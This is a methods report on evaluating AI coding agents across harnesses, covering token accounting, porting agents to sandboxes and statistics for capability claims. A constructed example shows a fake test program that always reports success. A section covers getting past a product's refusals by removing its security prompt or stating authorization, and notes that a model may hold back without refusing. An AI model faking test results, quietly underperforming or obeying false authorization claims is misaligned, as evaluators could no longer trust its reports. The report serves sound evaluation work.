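Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* documents several ways to get Claude Code's token count wrong:

- The `usage` field in the final result leaves out subagents, while `modelUsage` includes them.
- When the model calls several tools at once, the stream contains several messages with the same ID and the same token count. Only one of them should count.
- The output count on each message is a placeholder from before the model wrote its reply. The real count is in the final result.
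- Cached text has separate fields. In a sample result in *zag-cli 0.16.0*, `input_tokens` is 7, but the model received 38,511 tokens when cached text is included.
- Since version 2.1.277, a resumed session's total includes its earlier attempts, so adding the totals counts those attempts twice. In older versions, adding them was correct.
- After a crash, all the totals may be zero.

Token counts are harder to compare between products because each product may count differently. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 terminal tasks. OpenCode and OpenHands reported input and output tokens separately, while Goose reported only a total. By these counts, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose reports totals.

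Vats and Golev's own numbers give reason to doubt Goose's total. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, it works out at about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per turn, compared with roughly 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent's first request averaged about 1,400 tokens in Liu and Han's GLM-5.3-Flash runs, and later requests normally repeat the earlier text. Goose also puts a list of the project's files in its prompt. Its total probably leaves out most of the repeated text, perhaps by counting only the last request. If so, much of the 40-fold gap comes from differences in how tokens are counted, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes.

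They also warn that the definition of a "turn" differs between harnesses, and that one turn may include several model calls. According to the Go project's 2026 code, ATIF now has an optional field, `llm_call_count`, for the number of model calls made in a step. Running both harnesses under Inspect avoids most of these problems, because the same software then counts every model call.

### A constructed example

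In a hypothetical run, an evaluator tests a model in Claude Code and gets three different totals for the input, all including cached text.

| Source | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log, adding up the main agent's messages | 5 | 102,000 |
| Agent's log, `modelUsage` in the final result | Not given | 105,000 |
| Bridge log | 7 | 108,000 |

The evaluator can reconcile them in five steps.

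1. Remove duplicates. Two of the five messages have the same ID, because the model called two tools in one reply. That request had 18,000 input tokens. Counting it once leaves four calls and 84,000 tokens.
2. Add the subagent. Its session file contains two calls with 21,000 tokens between them. The total is now six calls and 105,000 tokens, which agrees with `modelUsage`.
3. Match these six calls to the bridge log, using the IDs of their tool calls. One call in the bridge log, with 3,000 tokens, has no partner.
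4. Read the unmatched request. It could be a background call, or one whose reply Inspect's tool approval rejected, since the agent never receives such a reply. But this request lacks Claude Code's system prompt and asks for a test program that always reports success. A script in the sandbox must have sent it.
5. Check the sandbox. Both logs contain the message "all tests passed", but both got it from Claude Code. The evaluator runs the original tests in a clean copy, and they fail.

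The evaluator counts the run as a failure that used 108,000 input tokens and reports the fake test program separately. The agent's log alone would have shown a lower token count and left out the script's call to the model.

Matching by ID can need an extra step because some model companies, such as Mistral, may give several tool calls the same ID. The bridge then sends the agent new IDs and normally lists them in the `agent_tool_call_ids` field.

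### What another evaluator needs

To check a comparison between a product agent and the evaluator's own harness, a second evaluator needs at least the following for both:

- The exact versions of the model, the harness and the evaluation software, with all settings and the command that started each run.
- The complete bridge log. If there was no bridge, one full captured request from each harness would at least show the system prompt and tool definitions.
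- The agent's original logs, including subagent files, and the code of any converter.
- The final files, or a list of changes to them, and the scoring program's output. Transluce, which makes software for reading transcripts, describes Harbor's folder for each run as holding the agent's records, the scoring records, the configuration and the result. The evaluator should check whether this includes the files the agent changed.
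- A table with one row per run, including reruns and discarded runs. It should give the outcome, the reason the run ended, the number of model calls by each kind of agent, and separate counts of new input, cached input and output.

Liu and Han have published a table of runs, their analysis scripts and configuration files for the first round of their study. They plan to release full trajectories for mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, but only the tool calls and results for Claude Code. Other researchers will be able to recalculate the scores and costs, but not read what the model wrote between tool calls in Claude Code.

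Logs from a dangerous-capability test may contain a working attack. The evaluator may then have to publish only the table of results and share the logs privately with whoever checks the work.

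## Which changes alter what the agent can do?

Some changes made when porting an agent to an offline sandbox only connect it to the test. A placeholder key or a closed standard input doesn't affect the model, as long as the product's prompt, tool definitions and settings arrive unchanged and the replies come back intact. Other changes reduce what the agent can do, such as removing a search tool or lowering the reasoning effort, or increase it, such as allowing a second attempt. An evaluator can distinguish these kinds of change by comparing a recorded request from the ported agent with one from the unmodified product.

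A connection that works badly can still cost more than a missing tool.

### Getting the answer out

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw on 350 real GitHub issues with the model GLM 5.1. Their minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the task's container and sent it the task. OpenClaw solved 19.3 percent of the issues this way and 71.2 percent with a full adapter, averaged over three runs each. (Liu and Han quote 19.1 and 73.4 percent, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

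Most of the loss came from how the agent submitted its work. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, which lists every changed line in a strict format. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable, and 69.1 percent of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the project's files, and the evaluation software generated the patch by comparing them with the originals. Fewer than 1.5 percent of those patches failed to apply.

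About 63 percent of the minimal adapter's usable patches solved the issue. If the unusable patches had applied and solved issues at the same rate, the score would have been about 63 percent, so the patch format accounts for roughly 43 of the 52 lost points. This is a rough estimate, because the usable patches may have belonged to easier tasks.

A hacking test can miss successes in the same way, for example if the agent finds the target secret but reports it in its closing message instead of the required file. The full adapter is a good model for a port because it doesn't change the harness's own prompt, tools or stopping rule. It only sets the task text and the limits and collects the result, even after a timeout or an error.

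Some drops in score are intended. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the later project history, where agents could find the official fix, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. An evaluator who compared such a port with a customer's copy would see a drop unrelated to the model's skill.

### Tools

Liu and Han changed single parts of their harnesses and ran the same tasks again. The table gives the number of attempts that passed. If a cell has several numbers, each comes from a separate run.

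| Change | Model and harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-editing tools removed | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 36, 35, 35 of 45 | 36, 37 of 45 |
| Shell removed | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 36, 35, 35 of 45 | 34 of 45 |
| Release from a year earlier | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 36, 35, 35 of 45 | 34 of 45 |
| Time limit raised from 1.6 to 10 hours | Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode | 31 of 89 | 32 of 89 |
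| Output limit raised from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode | 86 of 146 | 99 of 146 |
| Thinking turned off | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent | 28 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Thinking turned off | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Claude Code | 21 of 90 | 22 of 87 |
| Thinking turned off | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode | 15 of 88 | 16 of 86 |
| Thinking turned off | HY4-Preview in Claude Code | 23 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

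The first three changes left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its normal range, although 45 tasks are too few to reveal a small loss. Without a shell, the model could not run tests or any other code, but it still fixed 34 of 45 hard bugs. Evidently a strong model can fix many bugs just by reading and editing files. It could hardly break into a network that way, so this result does not apply to hacking tasks.

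The result for the file-editing tools probably carries over better, because a shell can do everything those tools do. Liu and Han cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which capable models did as well with only a shell, at lower cost. But they also cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. If a company trains its model to use its own product's tools, removing those tools could lower the model's performance more than it did here.

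### Releases

The year-old release of Claude Code barely changed the score but cut the cost per task by more than half. That release does not turn on extended thinking by default, and the model wrote about a quarter as much.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a product agent derived from Gemini CLI, to one fixed model and ran each release twice on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The pass rate varied between 23 and 39 percent with no significant trend. The latest releases used about 70 percent more tokens per task than the first nine.

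They attribute the changes in score to differences between releases, because the two runs of each release had similar overall scores. But the two runs still had different results on about 12 percent of tasks. By a rough calculation, that much chance variation would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about 10 points. Some releases were probably worse than others, but by less than the 16-point range suggests.

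Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded one release because a bug severely restricted its tools. An evaluator who had pinned that version would have tested an impaired agent and could have reproduced the same error in every run, so it is worth checking any version's tool list before pinning it.

They also sorted the code changes by the part of the harness affected and found that quality dropped most often with changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages the conversation. This is only a correlation, but it is relevant to a bridge, which intervenes where the product communicates with the model.

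### Limits on output, time and tokens

On the larger set of 447 tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The output limit probably explains part of this. Replies hit Claude Code's output limit in 52 runs, but only one run ended there, because Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, which OpenCode does not do. When Liu and Han left out the tasks where either harness hit a limit or had a technical fault, OpenCode's deficit against Claude Code fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points.

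They then raised OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks, running each task twice at each setting. Passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146. If the limit made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.076). The larger limit probably helps, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

Raising the time limit reduced the number of runs that timed out from 12 to zero, but OpenCode passed only one more task. Most of the runs that had timed out were evidently not close to succeeding.

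A tight token limit can lower scores much more. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses each passed between 82.7 and 82.9 percent of tasks. Liu and Han then rescored the finished runs, counting every run that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5 percent, OpenCode's to 49.2 and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7. A real limit might lower scores less, because an agent that knows its budget can write less. Still, a tight limit is not fair to every harness, even if it counts only the tokens the model writes.

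### Thinking and long conversations

The effect of turning off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, depended on both the model and the harness. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent's score fell 11 points, while Claude Code's and OpenCode's rose slightly. With thinking off, Claude Code and OpenCode took more steps and mini-SWE-agent took fewer, so the extra steps may have made up for the missing reasoning.

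Claude Code also lost 11 points with HY4-Preview, though that comparison used only one run per setting and the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.27). An evaluator whose bridge drops the reasoning-effort setting therefore can't rely on someone else's finding that dropping it did no harm with another model.

When running Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other harnesses solved only 3 of those 11, so the lack of compaction lowered its score by at most about 7 points. Lewis's *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares an agent with and without added context management on 169 bug-fixing tasks. The gain from context management was largest with a window of about 20,000 tokens and close to zero with 262,000, although Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, which may have affected the comparison. An attack on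 a network can take far more steps than a bug fix, so broken compaction could have a larger effect in a hacking test than in these comparisons.

### When the product refuses security work

Ordinary coding benchmarks cannot show whether a product will refuse a dangerous task. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find, exploit or repair 40 real security flaws for which organizations had paid rewards. With OpenAI's o3, Codex CLI refused 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.37 percent for the researchers' own harness. Codex CLI with o4-mini refused 11.2 percent of the time, and Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet never refused.

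Zhang and colleagues think the system prompts may be the reason. Codex's prompt set strict bounds on what the agent could do and required it to be "safe", while theirs described the model as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty. The harnesses also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Codex with o3 exploited 19 of the 40 flaws despite its refusals, while the researchers' harness exploited 15. Each agent had up to three attempts per task, which reduced the effect of refusals. If refusals were independent, a rate of 14.1 percent would block all three attempts on only about 0.3 percent of tasks, but they probably cluster on the same tasks. Refusals would lower scores more in a test with one attempt. These results come from 2025 models and an early version of Codex, so the rates may be quite different now.

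Claude Code's prompt has contained rules about security work. *Claude Code System Prompt*, an unofficial copy captured on 9 December 2025, tells the model to help with authorized security testing, defensive work, hacking competitions and education, and to refuse destructive techniques, mass targeting and attacks on software supply chains. Tools that serve both attackers and defenders, including exploits, require "clear authorization context", such as a competition or a paid security test. Another unofficial copy, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, has the same paragraph.

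The wording in *claude-code-reverse*, an undated copy, is much stricter. It begins "Assist with defensive security tasks only" and rules out creating or improving any code that someone might use maliciously. An agent that followed it would have to refuse nearly every exploit task. The choice of release can therefore determine whether a test is possible, so the evaluator should check this wording in the first request the bridge records.

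One reason to keep the prompt as shipped is that the results then reflect what a customer gets, including refusals. Another is that OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggest that a production prompt and harness help keep an agent away from systems outside its task.

But keeping that paragraph of the prompt weakens a claim that the model lacks a capability. A failure caused by the paragraph is poor evidence about the model, because an attacker can lie about having permission or use the same model in another harness.

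A sensible first step is to keep the prompt and say in the task's scope statement that the test is authorized. That claim is true and meets the condition in the 2025 prompt, and a real attacker could falsely make the same claim.

If the agent still refuses, the evaluator can remove the security paragraph, for example with Inspect SWE's `filter` option, then repeat those tasks and report both results. Removing the whole prompt would also remove the instructions on tools and planning that make the product worth testing. The filter must remove the same text from every request.

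Editing the prompt does not affect the model's training or the company's content filters. If refusals continue without the paragraph, the evaluator needs a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which only the company can supply if the model is closed. The model may also hold back without openly refusing, for instance by describing a flaw instead of exploiting it. A count of refusal messages would miss this, so someone has to read a sample of the failures.

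### How to check a port

The following checks go from cheap to expensive.

1. Run tasks the model has already solved in the evaluator's own harness. Between them, they should use every part of the port: editing a file, running a command for several minutes, searching the document store, continuing after compaction and handing in an answer. A fault as common as the unusable patches would appear within the first few runs. Rarer faults take longer to find. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in ten, the evaluator needs 29 runs.

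2. Read the transcripts of tasks that only one harness passes. The reader is looking for a technical cause, such as a denied tool call, a reply that breaks off, a timeout or a refusal. Often there won't be one, because many of these tasks would come out differently in a rerun. A few tasks that both harnesses fail are worth reading too, since a fault in the sandbox can affect both.

3. Restore one change at a time. Under Inspect, the evaluator could start with the product's own effort and output settings, then add the beta features, and then any missing tools. Each time, the failed tasks should run both with and without the restored part.

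4. Compare the port with the unmodified product on harmless tasks. The unmodified copy should be the same release with its default settings and a direct connection to its company's servers. Web search should be off in both, or the tasks should be new enough that no solutions are online.

An experiment by Liu and Han shows why the third check needs runs without the restored part. They took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, mostly after a cut-off reply, and gave OpenCode the message Claude Code uses to make a model continue. OpenCode passed 63 percent of its attempts with the message and 59 percent without it. Tasks chosen because they failed once will often pass the next time, even if the evaluator changes nothing. Changes can also affect one another, so the evaluator should finish with a run that restores all the parts together.

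The result of the fourth check depends heavily on which tasks it uses. Claude Opus 5 fixed most of the bugs it was given without a shell, so a port with a broken shell might pass a check made up of ordinary bug fixes. Setting up a server or debugging a running program depends much more on the tools.

The evaluator should compare steps, tokens and tool calls as well as scores, because they can show changes in the agent that don't affect its score. One release of Qwen Code came out a day after its predecessor and had the same pass rate, 26 percent, but used 52 percent more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model.

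Harmless tasks don't reveal refusals or other problems specific to hacking, and running an unmodified product on hacking tasks with an open network is too dangerous. A compromise is to run the unmodified product on hacking tasks behind a network allowlist. Comparing the results with those from the same tasks run through the bridge, with provider-side search off in both, would show how much the bridge alone changes. The real key used with the allowlist should have a low spending limit, and the evaluator should cancel it afterwards.

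No evaluator can repeat all this for every release. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 518 releases of Codex in 293 days. A reasonable routine is to rerun the already-solved tasks whenever the product, the wrapper or Inspect changes version, and to repeat the full comparison for each new model or unexplained shift in token use.

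## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks rarely give the same score. A score gap between a product agent and the evaluator's own harness therefore means little until the evaluator knows how large a gap appears when nothing has changed. The evaluator can measure this by rerunning the same model on the same tasks in the same harness.

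### Why identical runs differ

A model chooses each token partly at random, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that two runs of the same task with the model DeepSWE-preview typically differed by the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always take the likeliest token, delayed the first difference only to about the 56th. Runs can still differ at that setting because the servers that run a model don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, and a small rounding difference can change a token.

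In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in the web framework Django. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder and fixed the bug.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The harnesses were simple and had no compaction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly cautions against treating this range as universal, so evaluators have to measure the spread on their own tasks.

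Memory and processor limits also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

Memory limits affect a port more than a native harness, because the product itself runs inside the sandbox and uses some of its memory. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports having to enlarge some sandboxes to 8 gigabytes after the program running the agent ran out of memory. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model's servers are busier at some hours, though it hasn't measured the effect. An evaluator should therefore alternate the two harnesses on the same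 machines instead of running them in different weeks.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of tasks that pass in one of two runs and fail in the other. It is usually larger than the change in score, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 that scored between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, yet 32.7 percent of the tasks passed in at least one run.

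The flip rate also gives a rough estimate of how much a score varies by chance. If a model passes a task with probability p, its result flips between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the difference between the two results. Over N tasks with an average flip rate F, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(F/N). For 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13 percent, that is 5.4 percentage points, and roughly three in ten pairs of identical runs would differ by more.

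To compare two harnesses, an evaluator needs to know how often task results flip between the harnesses and how often they flip when each harness is rerun. If both rates are 13 percent of tasks, the flips between harnesses are evidence of a harness effect only if they consistently favour one harness.

### The exact McNemar test

The exact McNemar test checks for such a lean. It ignores every task on which the two runs agree and assumes that neither harness is better, so each remaining task is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

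Suppose an evaluator runs 45 tasks in Claude Code and in ReAct, and the outcomes differ on six. If Claude Code passed all six, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. If it passed five and ReAct passed the other, the p-value is 0.22. If the outcomes differed on only five tasks, the p-value would be at least 0.063, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Tasks with different outcomes | Least uneven split that is significant | p |
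|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.063 at best |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |
| 62 | 40 to 22 | 0.030 |

In BountyBench, Codex CLI exploited 19 flaws and the researchers' own harness exploited 15. The test would give p = 0.125 even in the best case for Codex, where it exploited every flaw the other harness did and four more.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and the usual target is 80 percent. Liu and Han calculated it for their two sets of tasks, using the 14 percent flip rate they first saw between harnesses. With 45 tasks, power cannot exceed 62 percent for a difference of any size, and the test detects a difference of 12.9 points only half the time. With 447 tasks, it detects a difference of 5.2 points 80 percent of the time.

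These figures depend on the flip rate, which is the share of tasks on which two harnesses get different results. If the flip rate is 14 percent, their scores can't differ by more than 14 points, so "no difference" here rules out only gaps larger than that. A badly broken port would have a much higher flip rate, and 45 tasks would be more than enough to detect it.

Repeating the runs also helps detect smaller differences. At the typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Those numbers are for 500 tasks, and a smaller set needs more runs. Reruns reduce only the noise in the results on the tasks in the set. Running the same 45 tasks ten times still gives the evaluator a sample of only 45 tasks from which to generalize about network attacks.

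### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han made the fullest comparison so far that uses reruns as the control. They ran seven models offline in pinned versions of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which human annotators had judged to take more than an hour, and four also attempted the 447 others. The table shows how many of the 45 each model passed in each run.

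| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 21 and 20 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 18 | 20 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 17 and 18 | 19 (of 43) and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 10 |

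Each harness ranks first with some models and last with others. Averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between any two harnesses is 1.5 points, which is well within what chance could produce. Rerunning the hard tasks changed the outcome on a median of 13 percent of them. Changing the harness also changed 13 percent, while changing the model changed 26 percent.

Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses got different results on a task in both rounds of runs. The same harness won both times in five cases and the winner changed in seven, which is about what chance would give. The agents also tended to edit the same files whichever harness they ran in.

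On the 447 other tasks, the results rule out a true gap of more than 5 points in either direction for eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses. The other four comparisons all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. In two of them, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harness with Qwen3.8-27B. On the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. The 90 percent interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is 7 to 23 points.

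The 14-point lead is probably higher than the harness's true effect. It is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be partly due to luck. On the 447 other tasks, the same model's scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. The harness could still make a real difference for this model on hard tasks only, which would matter because dangerous-capability tests also rely on hard tasks.

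Two results show how a single run can mislead. HY4-Preview passed 26 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, the largest gap in the first round, but in the second round it passed 24 in every harness. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. When Liu and Han ran it again, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode (p = 0.024 after correcting for the number of comparisons). Someone who had made only that second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

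The results look similar on other kinds of work. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, the data rule out a gap of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

One weakness of Liu and Han's study is its benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found flaws in the benchmark's design and signs that models had seen its tasks in training, and concluded that the scores no longer measure coding ability well. A model that remembers a fix needs little help from its harness, so Liu and Han may have underestimated how much harnesses matter on unfamiliar tasks.

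Arjmandi avoided this problem by using 80 tasks that were private or newer than the models. He compared each company's own harness with deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models, and ran every task twice. Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. Neither difference is close to significant, but 80 tasks are too few to rule out a real difference.

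### An upper bound on the product's advantage

A researcher who claims that one harness is better has to show that the gap isn't due to chance, but an evaluator who claims that a model is unable to do something has to show that the product agent isn't much stronger than the harness in which the model failed. A non-significant difference doesn't show this. Small tests almost never find significant differences, so an evaluator who treated "not significant" as "equal" would be most likely to conclude that the two are equal when the test was smallest.

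The evaluator needs an upper bound, the largest advantage for the product that the data still allow. Let b be the number of tasks that only the product passes, c the number that only the evaluator's harness passes, and N the number of tasks. With 95 percent confidence, the product's true advantage is below roughly

(b − c)/N + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose the harnesses disagree on six of 45 tasks and each wins three. The measured difference is zero and p is 1, but the bound is about 9 points. If they disagree on 62 of 447 tasks and each wins 31, the bound is about 3 points. The formula is an approximation and is unreliable when there are few disagreements.

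This bound equals the upper end of the 90 percent interval that Liu and Han report for Claude Code and the much plainer mini-SWE-agent on the larger set of tasks.

| Model | Claude Code's lead (points) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | −3.7 to +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | 0.0 to +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 |

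The average over the four models is close to zero, with an upper bound of 1.2 points. But an evaluator testing a Claude model should use the last row, because harness effects differ between models and Claude Code is Anthropic's own product. In that row, Claude Code may be almost 4 points stronger.

The Claude row also shows how a statistical correction can work against safety. The lead has p = 0.057, which rises to 0.17 after correcting for three comparisons. The correction reduces the chance of reporting a harness effect that doesn't exist, but increases the chance of missing a real one. Missing a real effect is the worse mistake when claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

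A harness that leads by only a few points can also pass a large share of the tasks failed in another. Of the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 ran to completion in all three harnesses, it failed 27 in mini-SWE-agent but passed 11 of those 27 in Claude Code. It might have passed some of them on a second run in mini-SWE-agent too, but Liu and Han ran the model only once per task in each harness. Either way, one failure in one harness is poor evidence that the model can't do the task.

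For Claude Opus 4.8, Arjmandi's interval puts Anthropic's harness anywhere from 10 points behind to 7.5 points ahead, and he says this does not establish equivalence. METR's published comparison gives the share of resampled task sets on which each product came out ahead, which indicates the direction of a difference but not how large it could be.

The evaluator should decide before the test how large an advantage would undermine the claim. Liu and Han first set this margin at 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after running the larger set, because 5 points was about the smallest difference that set could detect. That is reasonable for a study of harnesses, but in a safety test the margin should depend on the danger. If 3 more points would move a model over a company's threshold for stronger safeguards, it is not enough to rule out an advantage of more than 5.

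Ruling out smaller differences takes many more tasks. If two harnesses have the same true success rate but their results differ on 14 percent of tasks, the evaluator needs about 350 tasks for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point advantage. Ruling out a 2-point advantage with the same probability takes about 2,200.

### Equal budgets

A tight limit on tokens, steps or time favours the harness that uses less of it, and which harness uses less depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code averaged 104. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode.

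Harnesses don't all offer the same limits. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands at 40 turns, but OpenCode had no such setting. Depending on the model, 12 or 29 percent of OpenCode's runs reached 40 turns or more. OpenCode gained little from having no cap, because most of those runs failed.

How a test scores runs that reach the time limit can also change the result. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded the code as it stood. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs and Anthropic's harness in one. In 11 of the 32, the agent had already written a working solution. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered deepagents' score by 7 points and made Anthropic's harness look clearly better.

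For an inability claim, the best token budget is large enough that it hardly affects either harness. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of harness. It plotted each agent's score against the tokens used, counting runs still unfinished at each point as failures. If the curve is flat by the end, more tokens would probably not help. Claude Code's curve was still rising, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

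The repeat was necessary because a plot of finished runs can't show what an agent would do with a larger budget. METR's agents knew how many tokens they had left, and an agent that is running out may submit whatever it has. If a larger budget raises the score, the evaluator should keep increasing the budget for both harnesses until the score stops improving or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker would pay. The evaluator should also report how many runs in each harness ended at each limit.

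Harnesses can also be compared at equal spending, to see which gives an attacker more for a fixed sum. Over two runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han calculated a cost of 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. For the price of one attempt in Claude Code, an attacker could make about three in OpenCode, and extra attempts can greatly raise the chance of solving a task. In one harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4 percent of tasks on one attempt and 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts.

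### Rare successes on dangerous tasks

Most of this evidence comes from software tasks that the models pass between 25% and nearly 100% of the time. Dangerous-capability tests often include tasks that a model almost never completes, and a difference in percentage points is the wrong measure for those.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 1 percent of attempts in the evaluator's harness and 3 percent in the product. The 2-point gap is within most of the bounds above, but the success rate is three times as high in the product. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the evaluator's harness and a 95 percent chance in the product.

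A typical test is too small to reliably distinguish a 1 percent success rate in the evaluator's harness from a 3 percent rate in the product. With 40 attempts in each, the most likely result in the evaluator's harness is no successes, and the product would probably have one or two. Zero successes in 40 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of just over 7 percent. Telling 1 percent from 3 percent reliably would take roughly 800 attempts per harness.

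A difference between harnesses on bug fixes may also not hold on attacks. In Arjmandi's runs with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on 61 tasks from real software projects but 24 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. He divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test, but it is a reason not to assume that a result on one kind of task holds for another. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks included six on security. Over 12 attempts each, Goose solved one and the other two harnesses solved two, which is too few to compare them.

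Comparing how far a model gets in each harness takes far fewer attempts than comparing how often it finishes. A network attack has stages, such as finding a vulnerable machine, getting a password and reaching the target, and a model that never finishes may still complete the first two often. But the harness may matter most at the last stage, so several dozen extra attempts at the few tasks the model came closest to finishing are probably more useful than another run of the whole set.

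## What have same-task comparisons found?

When researchers have run the same model on the same tasks in a commercial coding agent and in a plainer harness, the commercial agent has usually scored about the same or slightly worse. The largest exception is a 2025 cybersecurity test. Running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's o3 repaired 36 of 40 security flaws, compared with only 14 in the researchers' own harness, although that harness also had much tighter limits.

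### METR's comparison

METR's February 2026 measurements come closest to the choice an evaluator faces, because they compare two products with METR's default harnesses. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using Inspect SWE's ready-made agents, to which it added token-usage messages and retries. It compared the results with the time horizons it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

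METR then resampled its results many times and compared the two time horizons in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. That leans towards Triframe, but a conventional two-sided test would count the difference as significant only if the share were below 2.5 percent.

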